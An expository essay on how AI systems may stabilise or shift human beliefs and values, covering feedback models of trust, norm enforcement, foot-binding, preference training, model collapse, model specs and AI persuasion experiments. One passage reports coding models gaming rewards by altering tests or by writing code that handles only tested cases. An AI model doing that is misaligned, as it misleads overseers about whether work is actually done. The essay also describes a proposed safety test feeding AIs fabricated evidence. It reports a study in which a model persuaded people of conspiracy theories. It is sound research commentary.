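Whether borrowed confidence keeps growing depends on how much of it returns after passing from users to the AI and back. The confidence one user reports is multiplied by λ₁ when it reaches the AI, then by λ₂ when it reaches each of the N − 1 users, so the total that comes back is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the original amount. Borrowed confidence dies away if this product is below 1, but if the product is above 1, it grows exponentially, while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate.

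With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, their product is 4. Borrowed confidence then quadruples every two rounds and grows about a millionfold in 20 rounds, while each user makes only 20 measurements, so new measurements soon have almost no influence. Qiu and colleagues ran numerical tests 15 times at each setting. The group approached the true value when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false one in every run when it was 1.1. At exactly 1, the group still tended toward the truth but became overconfident.

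With 100 users, the product passes 1 once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, which the paper calls a relatively weak condition. A larger group does not necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows. The paper notes that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

The central theorem appears to contain a notation error. As printed, it has private estimates failing to reach the truth above the threshold. But a private estimate is the average of a person's own measurements, which nobody else influences, so it approaches the true value however much that person trusts the AI. The proof in the appendix is about the combined belief, and the theorem makes sense only if it is too.

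The result gives the group zero probability of ending up *exactly* at the true value, but it doesn't specify how far off the group will be. The errors in the model are independent, so the average of the first 100 measurements is about ten times as accurate as a single one, and the group might lock in an estimate that is only trivially wrong. A serious mistake is more likely if everyone's early measurements share an error in the same direction, which the model rules out. Bloodletting had this problem, since every physician saw flushed patients turn pale and quiet.

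The model also assumes that people never adjust their trust in the AI based on results. The appendix extends the theorem to trust that changes slowly, as long as the product stays above 1, but even there, people don't trust the AI less when its advice fails. A farmer who loses two crops after following the AI probably would trust it less, and if enough farmers did, the product would fall below 1. A wrong answer about whose suffering matters doesn't cause a crop to fail, so someone who received one would need some other reason to trust the AI less.

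### When no observations arrive

The same equations can describe a question that nothing tests. Give each user an opening view, let everyone be equally confident, and suppose that no measurements follow and that the AI has no view of its own. Write c for the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If c is below 1, each user's belief settles at:

(1 − c) × own opening view + c × the group's average opening view

A user's own view counts directly with weight 1. The group's average comes back through the AI with weight c on the first round trip, c² on the second and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − c). Dividing by the total weight gives the formula. If a user starts at 1 in a group that averages 0.3, she ends up at 0.65 when c is 0.5 and at 0.37 when c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the weight on the group's average grows without limit, so everyone moves to that average and becomes increasingly certain.

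The formula has no term for the truth. Staying below the threshold lets the group find the right answer to a factual question when measurements keep coming in, but on an untested question it only preserves some disagreement. That disagreement is still useful, because a society that later gets the chance to correct itself will need people who doubt the consensus.

If some people start out more confident, their views count for more. Suppose ten of the hundred users are mine owners, each ten times as confident as any of the other ninety. The owners' views would then make up just over half of the average the group converges on, and no later evidence would show whether their confidence was justified.

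Below the threshold, this group's average view would drift if plays or new generations kept changing people's private views. Above it, the group is so confident that later changes in private views have less and less effect. So an AI that merely repeats what people think can stop an untested belief from drifting, but only if people keep mistaking their own opinions for independent support.

### Simulated users and real ones

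Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both a group of 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people held short opinions on one of four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, the authority gave its view after seeing opinions from the group, and the simulated people revised their own. Another model then rated every opinion from 0 to 1.

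On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on it began in two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost every agent was near 0.9.

The formula above would have put this group near 0.5, but the agents drifted far from their average and then stuck, so the simulation does not illustrate the theorem very well. The instructions may be part of the reason. They told agents that the authority was an expert, forbade them to call the issue complex and required them to take an unambiguous stance, whereas people who use chatbots can decline to take a position or change the subject. The agents also had no evidence to consider apart from one another's opinions, and the paper lists adding such evidence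 as future work.

The real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely each set of messages spread across the tree. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

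Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence about new versions was stronger. On all three dates with data, the trend in diversity turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other measures of diversity showed the same pattern, though the results for one version were ambiguous. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and neither was in the main measure.

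Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Their lay summary for the conference where they presented the work mentions only the drops. What they measured also differs from what they fear, since two users who ask about abortion, one strongly for it and one strongly against, contribute the same concept. The range of topics could therefore narrow while moral disagreement stayed the same, or people could come to agree while discussing as many topics as before.

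### What holds a norm in place

Many norms lasted for centuries before AI existed, so something else must have kept them from drifting. One possible explanation is punishment. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) found that punishment can stabilize other behaviors as well as cooperation.

They considered people who punish anyone who breaks a rule, and also anyone who fails to punish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person loses 2 points by obeying the rule, 1 by punishing somebody and 5 by being punished. Breaking the rule then saves 2 points but loses 5, and obeying it while refusing to punish others saves 1 but loses 5. Once nearly everyone behaves like this, nobody gains by stopping. This result doesn't depend on what the rule requires, so punishment works equally well for enforcing a rule to share food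 and a rule to keep miners away from the medicine.

We still need to explain how people come to punish wrongdoers, since punishment also benefits those who leave the punishing to others (Henrich and Boyd 2001). But once a norm exists, punishment can protect it even if the norm helps nobody. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as helpful ones, because their evolution depends on how much they burden individuals, not on whether they benefit the group.

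*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this can happen with real people. Participants in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund paid out only 80 cents, split equally among the four, so contributing made the group poorer, whereas in most experiments of this type it makes the group richer. Without punishment, people began by contributing a fair amount but soon gave up, and the average contribution was 0.7 units per round. When they could pay to fine one another, the average was 3.4, and most of the fines fell on people who contributed little.

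In a second experiment, the researchers showed the rules to other participants and paid them for correctly guessing what most people would consider appropriate. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that didn't waste the group's money. Some participants also saw a record of an earlier group's game, and those who saw more punishment condemned non-contributors more strongly. These were short games for small sums, so they don't establish how long such a norm would last. But the norm decayed when participants couldn't enforce it and survived when they could, as one would expect if enforcement, rather than the absence of a test, keeps an untested norm in place.

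People also enforce norms they privately reject. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He argued that it made communist governments in Eastern Europe look much more popular than they were. Citizens pretended to be enthusiastic because they feared that their neighbours would denounce them, and their pretence made the neighbours afraid too.

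Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, asked why people would help to enforce such a norm as well as obey it. They argue that someone who only obeys may look like an opportunist, and that criticising others is an easy way to appear sincere. Willer (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which participants who had conformed under social pressure went on to criticise a lone dissenter in public.

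The 2005 paper tests the idea in a computer simulation. A few "true believers" always obey the norm and may press others to obey, while everyone else privately opposes it. An opponent gives in if the share of neighbours pressing for obedience, minus the share pressing against it, exceeds the strength of the opponent's conviction. In a population where everyone observes everyone else, the unpopular norm could not take over, because one true believer among a thousand people exerts very little pressure. But if each person sees only four neighbours, a true believer is one of the four people each of those neighbours sees. A neighbour may then give in and begin pressing others, which can spread the norm.

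Outside the simulation, researchers have often found people who wrongly think they are alone in their doubts. Centola and colleagues cite surveys from the late 1960s in which white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

A norm of this kind can therefore stay unchanged in public while private opinion drifts away from it. Eventually most people may no longer hold the belief, but nobody can see that the consensus has gone.

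### How foot-binding ended

Such a norm can collapse quickly once people learn what others think. Kuran's explanation was that each person will speak out only after a certain number of others have. In a group of ten people who all privately oppose a norm, one might speak out alone, the second after one other person has, the third after two others have, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the second person needs two others to go first, only one person speaks and the norm looks as secure as ever. The two groups have almost the same private opinions, which helps explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everybody, including the people who brought it about.

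The political scientist Gerry Mackie described a moral example in "Ending Footbinding and Infibulation" (1996). For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet from early childhood, breaking the arch and leaving the girls in pain and barely able to walk. Mackie thought marriage kept the practice going. Families with sons expected a respectable bride to have bound feet, so parents who stopped binding on their own would ruin their daughter's chances of marrying. The practice could therefore continue even if every family in a district would have preferred to stop.

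Reformers therefore needed many families to stop together. From the late nineteenth century they founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first, because it gave members' daughters families to marry into. The reformers also told people that women elsewhere had natural feet. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

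Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates gave a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with elderly women in many rural areas. They argued that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork that earned money for the family, and that it ended when factory-made cloth destroyed the value of this work. If they are right, the pledges explain less of the decline. The two accounts are compatible, since the falling value of girls' work could have made parents willing to stop, and the pledges could have let them stop together. But Mackie's account explains more about why the practice ended so fast.

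Neither explanation involves anyone discovering that foot-binding hurt. Mothers who bound their daughters' feet usually knew that already, because they had gone through it themselves. Mackie's mechanism also applies to good norms as well as bad ones, so a valuable norm could disappear in a generation too if people keep it mainly because they think everybody else supports it.

### Has selection among cultures weakened?

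The economist Robin Hanson thinks that modern societies should worry less about values that are stuck and more about values that are drifting. He set out the argument in an essay called "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024) and in many blog posts:

1. Human beings prosper by copying one another, and this works because they tend to copy people and groups that succeed.
2. Individuals can vary in how they farm or build, so good methods can spread within a society. They cannot easily vary in its basic norms, because others punish them if they try.
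3. Norms therefore improve mainly through selection among whole cultures, when some flourish and others shrink or disappear.
4. In the past there were a great many small cultures, most of them poor, and famine, disease and war soon destroyed those with harmful norms. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, and they are rich, peaceful and in constant contact.
5. Norms now also change faster than they used to, so they wander away from what helps a society survive.

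His main example is falling birth rates. If this continues, he expects small, isolated groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace today's dominant culture as it shrinks.

Researchers take seriously the process that Hanson thinks has weakened. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* presents it as a plausible explanation of large cooperative ventures such as warfare and shared irrigation, which are hard to explain by individual advantage alone. In the model at the start of this section, Hanson's claim is that the pull on norms toward a particular point has weakened and the noise has increased. The number of cultures also matters. If a thousand societies drift independently, a few will arrive at good norms by luck and others can copy them, which they can't do if all societies drift together.

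But selection favoured norms that helped a society survive, even if they were morally wrong. A society that enslaved its neighbours and took their land could do very well under such selection, and so might the society with the mines, since its mines are profitable. Hanson mostly writes about whether norms are adaptive, meaning whether they help a culture last and spread, not whether they are just. So his argument can be correct without implying that earlier societies had a better way of correcting moral mistakes.

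It is also uncertain whether modern values are drifting. In recent decades, attitudes to women's work and to homosexuality have moved in the same direction in many rich countries. If each country's values were drifting independently, they would have moved in different directions. Cofnas's view that prosperity and widespread self-interest favour liberal values would explain the shared direction. Hanson can answer that these countries now share so much of their culture that they drift together, and that a single random drift often looks like a trend for a long time. It is hard to tell which of them is right because there is only one modern world to observe.

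Falling birth rates may not be a good example of an untested value either, because they cause problems that officials can measure, such as school closures and strained pension funds. Governments from South Korea to Hungary have tried to reverse the decline, with little success so far.

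## How are AI systems checked on facts and on values?

An AI that many people consult can keep an untested belief stable or let it drift, depending on what determines its answers. Developers shape those answers in two stages. First, they train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, from which it learns much of what people have written, both true and false. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, they score the model's answers to questions and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. A computer program can score answers to some questions by checking whether they are correct, but the scores for moral questions come from what people think of the answers.

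### A sum and a family decision

Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13, which is 9. The model makes 16 attempts, and four of them reach the correct answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives those four attempts 1 point and the other twelve 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, training makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to that difference. Developers call this kind of score a *verifiable reward*. For software, the program runs tests on the code, and for formal proofs it checks each step.

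Agreement among attempts does not affect the scoring. If fifteen had ended in 3 and only one in 9, only the one that ended in 9 would have earned a point.

Suppose someone writes that her mother can no longer live safely alone but refuses to leave her house, and asks whether it would be wrong to move her into a care home. The model writes two answers. Answer A stresses the mother's right to take risks with her own life, and answer B says that serious danger can justify overruling her. There is no stored correct answer that a program could check these against, so the developer asks raters which is better. It then trains a *preference model* on many such ratings to predict which answer people would prefer, and uses those predictions as the score.

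Many preference models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. A rater who noticed something the other 99 missed counts for one vote in a hundred.

Training can also turn a majority into near unanimity, because it favours the answer with the higher score rather than reproducing the raters' disagreement. Developers usually limit training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model was equally likely to give either. The standard formula then gives new odds of A over B of 70/30 raised to the power of 1/k, where k is the strength of the penalty. With k = 1, the model gives A 70 per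 cent of the time, but with k = 0.2 the odds are about 69 to 1, and it gives A more than 98 per cent of the time.

There may also be few raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used shortly before ChatGPT. The method relied on about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time across tasks of all kinds.

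Developers can replace some raters with a written statement of values. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a language model judge which of two answers better fitted a list of principles, and they trained the preference model partly on those judgments. Writing the values down makes the standard visible, but people still wrote the principles, and the judging model learned from human text what words such as "harmful" mean.

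A developer in the society with the mines could therefore build a model that does arithmetic perfectly but advises physicians to keep scarce medicine from the miners. The owners' beliefs would largely determine the model's score on values but would not affect its score on arithmetic. Both scores would rise during training, so the developer would see nothing wrong.

### What checkable answers have allowed

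In 2021 OpenAI gave an early model a set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 55 per cent, and children between nine and twelve scored 60, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. The article attributes much of the later progress to mathematical answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained with automatic checks and no human ratings of the model's reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

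On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 families of related results from roughly 4,000 problems. For many of them, OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

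Results without a Lean proof have no such guarantee. The documentation accompanying the manuscripts warns that some of these results could have problems, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and the company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right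 or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

This case gives reason to hope that people can correct a false factual consensus. A sign error in mathematics has no physical effects that would reveal it, yet people found this one within a day because anyone with the training could follow the argument and see that it failed. A model that can pass such checks may also correct the people it learned from. If every mathematician believed a false theorem, a computer-checked proof that it was false would give them a strong reason to change their minds.

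Automatic checks have limits even in mathematics and programming. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the statement matches the problem they cared about and whether that problem was worth solving. Software tests are easier to game, and coding models have sometimes earned the reward by altering the tests or by writing code that handles only the cases tested.

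### Facts that no program can check

Most factual questions do not have an answer key. Even in mathematics, a key of final answers does not help in scoring a proof. According to Scientific American, problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, require proofs that are pages long. At research level, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten specialised problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

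Answers are harder to check outside mathematics. A program can check arithmetic during training, but none can score an explanation of why the Roman Republic fell or an opinion on whether lobsters feel pain. Developers instead rely on human raters, lists of points a good answer should cover, or other models acting as judges, much as they do for moral advice. Because most of history has no automatic check, a false belief about the Roman Republic could pass from text to raters to model as easily as a false moral belief.

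But a rater who doubts a historical claim can often look up a source, and some questions that have no answer today will have one later. A developer can score a forecast of next year's wheat harvest after the harvest, or train a model on thousands of old forecasts whose outcomes are known. Part of the care-home question is also factual, and a year later the daughter will know whether her mother fell, made friends or stopped eating. But most of her question was about how to weigh safety against unhappiness, and she will still have to decide that.

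### When models learn from models

As AI-written text spreads, new models increasingly train on what older ones produced. This can degrade the new models, an effect called *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

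Rare material disappears first. Suppose that 1 per cent of documents express a minority view and that the next model trains on 100 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them expresses the view is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the view is gone from every later generation, because a model cannot pass on a view that was missing from its training data. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain views far rarer than 1 in 100.

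Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model. The error grew without limit when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but never exceeded about 1.64 times the first generation's error when the output was added to the earlier data. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that the best-known predictions of collapse assume unrealistic conditions, such as developers discarding the human text.

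The other remedy is to check the output before training on it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), found that even an imperfect outside verifier can prevent the decline by picking out the better answers. But in the mathematical analysis in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2025), retraining on verified output improves a model at first and in the long run draws it toward the verifier's judgments. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

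Outside data thus both preserve variety and pull the model back toward the truth. For values, developers can preserve variety quite easily by keeping a wide range of human writing, so that a model still learns the arguments of people who reject the present consensus. Such an archive would contain both Richard Furman's defence of slavery and the writings of people who escaped it, but a developer would still need some other way to decide which to favour.

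The second is much harder to supply. New ratings would reflect the same consensus, and so would a list of principles written by people who share it. Yi and colleagues' result implies that a verifier of this kind could stop a model's moral answers from decaying into nonsense while fixing them at the verifier's own position. Ratings from the people a norm harms would add information that the owners' ratings lack, since miners know things about the mines that owners prefer not to know. But a developer would have to choose to ask the miners and then decide how much their ratings should count, and few developers in that society would think to ask.

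### When raters change their minds

Another problem with preference training is that the same person may give different answers on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including number of dependent children, years of life they would gain, past drinking, number of violent crimes committed and time spent waiting.

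The researchers planned five sessions for each person, up to three days apart, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and the results are based on their answers.

When participants faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when the considerations conflicted. People who weighed more factors were also less consistent, and people who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. A developer who dropped inconsistent raters to get cleaner data might therefore lose some of the more thoughtful ones.

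The researchers trained AI models on these choices, and the models made more errors for people whose choices were less stable. The comparison was between the 153 people whose answers and apparent priorities both changed more than the median and the 147 for whom both changed less. When each person had a separate model, the error rate in one common method was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. When a single language model learned from everyone's choices, it was 5 points higher. For the unstable group, predictions also got worse with time since training in three of four tests.

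Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues say that a developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what participants care about, but that a developer can't use a record of choices to distinguish them.

When a rater changes a factual judgment, the developer could often find out whether the new answer is better. If a surgeon changes her estimate of whether a patient's body will reject a kidney, the hospital can later see which estimate was closer. Three of the eight considerations in the study are predictions like this, namely the years of life gained, the hours a week the patient could work afterwards and the chance of rejection. But how many extra years for one patient should outweigh another's longer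 wait is a value judgment, which can't be checked this way. A developer who trains on the latest answers treats every change as learning, while one who averages all the answers treats every change as noise. Under averaging, an eighteenth-century Quaker who owned slaves for years and then freed them would have looked like an unreliable rater.

The study does not show how common such conversions are. It covered at most two weeks, the patients were imaginary, and the participants were not medical professionals. Much of what it measured may be ordinary wavering over hard choices. Opinion about slavery took decades to change, so a developer who collected ratings once during that time would have recorded opinion at only one moment.

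### Judging a value by its origin

A developer who cannot check a value against outcomes might ask instead where it came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what happens when this question is put to the values given to AI. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your justification for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill:

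1. Natural selection strongly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth. It favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants.
3. So the values it shaped are unjustified.

Some versions apply to all of morality, while others apply only to parts of it, such as the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

If any of these arguments is sound, a system trained on human preferences may inherit its makers' errors. Agreement among raters, even raters from societies that had never been in contact, would then be weak evidence that they were right, because they would all share the same source of error. It would also be less informative to check whether isolated societies reach the same conclusion, which is one of the better ways to tell moral discovery from the effects of power.

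Dale and Saad want AI systems to err toward changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, as long as human overseers can correct the systems later. These arguments challenge a value by pointing to its suspicious origin. Philosophers disagree about which of them work, so there is no accepted set of right answers to train on, and ordinary raters have no special skill in judging them. A model that learned to accept them too readily might give up well-founded beliefs, such as the importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad also argue that responding wrongly to such an argument could make a safe and powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe.

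They tentatively propose a "parliament" of several AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. To test it, they suggest giving the members fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an accident of evolution. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the rule requires consensus, a single vote against would block the killing.

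This caution protects bad values as well as good ones. In the society with the mines, a parliament that could not agree would leave the distribution of medicine unchanged. Dale and Saad accept that their approach is poorly suited to some situations, such as combat and motorway driving, where waiting can be as dangerous as acting. A continuing injustice seems to be another. Correction also depends on overseers who share the raters' evolutionary history and perhaps their upbringing. And a successful debunking argument only removes support for a belief, which leaves the question open. A failed proof does too, but mathematicians can then look for a proof that works and use a computer to check it.

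### Standards in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most widely used chatbots, have published documents describing how they want their models to handle such questions. OpenAI has published its *Model Spec* since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Both companies revise these documents, so this section describes the 2025 versions of the *Model Spec* and the constitution as first published.

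They agree that a model should state settled facts plainly, even to a user who would rather hear otherwise, and both use the shape of the earth as an example.

The *Model Spec* tells models to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on contested moral questions, generally without taking a side. The exception is clear violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide, which a model should call wrong. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, and cites the ethics of abortion as a question on which informed people disagree because their values differ. But it says much more about how the model should think. It asks Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual ones, and to spread its confidence across different moral views. It also says Claude should behave conventionally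 in nearly all cases, and should treat a conclusion that conflicts with basic norms most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

Under both documents, a model should follow the evidence on factual questions, while its firmness on moral questions depends largely on how far people agree. This is a reasonable safeguard against a model with strange ideas, but in 1760 it would have given a model more trouble recognizing that slavery was wrong. A model trained then to stand firm on fundamental rights would have needed a list of those rights, and most such lists left out enslaved people. A model trained to respect widely shared norms might have done better if its makers had included enslaved people when judging which norms were widely shared.

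Both companies provide for revising their documents, and each decides what to change in its own. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its *Model Spec* with a record of changes. In 2025 it compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and changed some passages as a result. Such a comparison can show where the company departs from public opinion, but not where public opinion is wrong. Anthropic's constitution says that parts of it will probably look mistaken in retrospect, perhaps deeply so, and that the company asks its models for comments on it.

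Still, there is a good argument that standards like these will be easier to correct than the customs they partly replace. Nobody published the rules of foot-binding, and a family that disliked them had no one to ask to change them. A critic of the *Model Spec* can quote a sentence they object to, show what follows from it and ask the company to defend it. If the company agrees with the critic, its next model can follow the new rule for hundreds of millions of users at once, whereas reformers in China had to collect pledges from one family after another.

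Researchers can also test a written standard in ways that they could not test an unwritten custom. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated a very large number of requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models diverged sharply on more than 70,000 of the requests, and the disagreements often pointed to passages where the written rules were contradictory or vague. This is a test of coherence, similar to the only kind of test that Quine thought was available in ethics. It shows developers where the rules fail to settle a case, but it does not test whether the rules settle cases correctly.

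Writing a rule down can also protect it. The United States Constitution prohibited Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and another clause prohibited amending that provision before then. The text protected the trade for twenty years, but opponents could also read in it exactly what stood in their way and when it would lapse. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

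The comparison with custom assumes that the written text governs the model. But much of what a chatbot conveys about how to live comes from the writing it learned from and its raters' habits, and no document could cover all of it. If a chatbot helps someone write a letter refusing a relative a loan and conveys a mistaken view of family duty, quite possibly nobody ever wrote that view down as a rule, so a critic would have no sentence to quote.

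## How does AI change what users believe and value?

A chatbot's mistaken view of family duty spreads only if its users adopt it. Researchers have good evidence that conversations with AI systems can change people's factual beliefs, sometimes for months. AI systems have also changed people's moral judgments in short experiments, but researchers know much less about how long those changes last or how often they happen outside experiments.

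### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Experiments published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suggested that facts can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. The 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. In the main condition, a chatbot running on an OpenAI model then argued against each participant's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had doubted that facts alone would have this effect, because someone who believes in a conspiracy can dismiss almost any evidence against it as part of the plot.

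Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, give the effects of the 2024 experiments as 0.79 and 1.15 times the typical spread in people's scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. In this follow-up, with 2,193 American believers, the researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, and roughly halved the length of the AI's replies for a third group. In a second experiment, some people received a single tailored message instead of a conversation. The effect persisted under all these changes. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

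People seem to have changed their minds mainly because of the evidence, not because they trusted the AI or enjoyed talking to it. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the AI's arguments worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be just as effective as the AI if they could produce comparable evidence. Few people could, since someone who believes a conspiracy theory might bring up anything from the moon landing to the death of a president.

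But arguments can persuade people of things that are false. In another 2026 paper, Costello and a larger team asked 2,724 Americans to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. The model raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it.

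In that paper, a later conversation that corrected the false claims also undid the new beliefs, and the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A developer could therefore protect users' factual beliefs to some extent by making a model more accurate. It is less clear that this would protect their values. A chatbot in the society with the mines could argue for withholding medicine from the miners while making only true statements about its price and the mines' profits.

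### Opinions about policy

Whether a government should adopt a policy depends partly on what the policy would do and partly on which results matter most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied opinions of this mixed kind in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

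The researchers paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to prepare. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, untrained people by 4.7, and the AI systems by about 14. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place still moved opinion by about four points less than the AI did. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

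The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

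This suggests that the AI changed many opinions by changing the factual beliefs behind them. Someone who hears that a new tax would save thousands of lives may come to support it while valuing lives as much as before. If the claim is false, correcting it could reverse the change. The experiment therefore shows that AI can change people's evaluative conclusions, but not that it can change what they ultimately care about.

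The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Another experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to it. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect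 on what they gave.

These experiments differ from the conspiracy experiments in too many ways to show that AI changes factual beliefs more durably than opinions about what to do. If it did, that would count against the idea that AI entrenches values especially easily. The conspiracy believers heard answers to their own reasons, and the researchers followed them for only two months. The people in the policy experiments heard a case for a position the researchers had assigned, and afterwards they probably kept hearing both sides from friends and the news.

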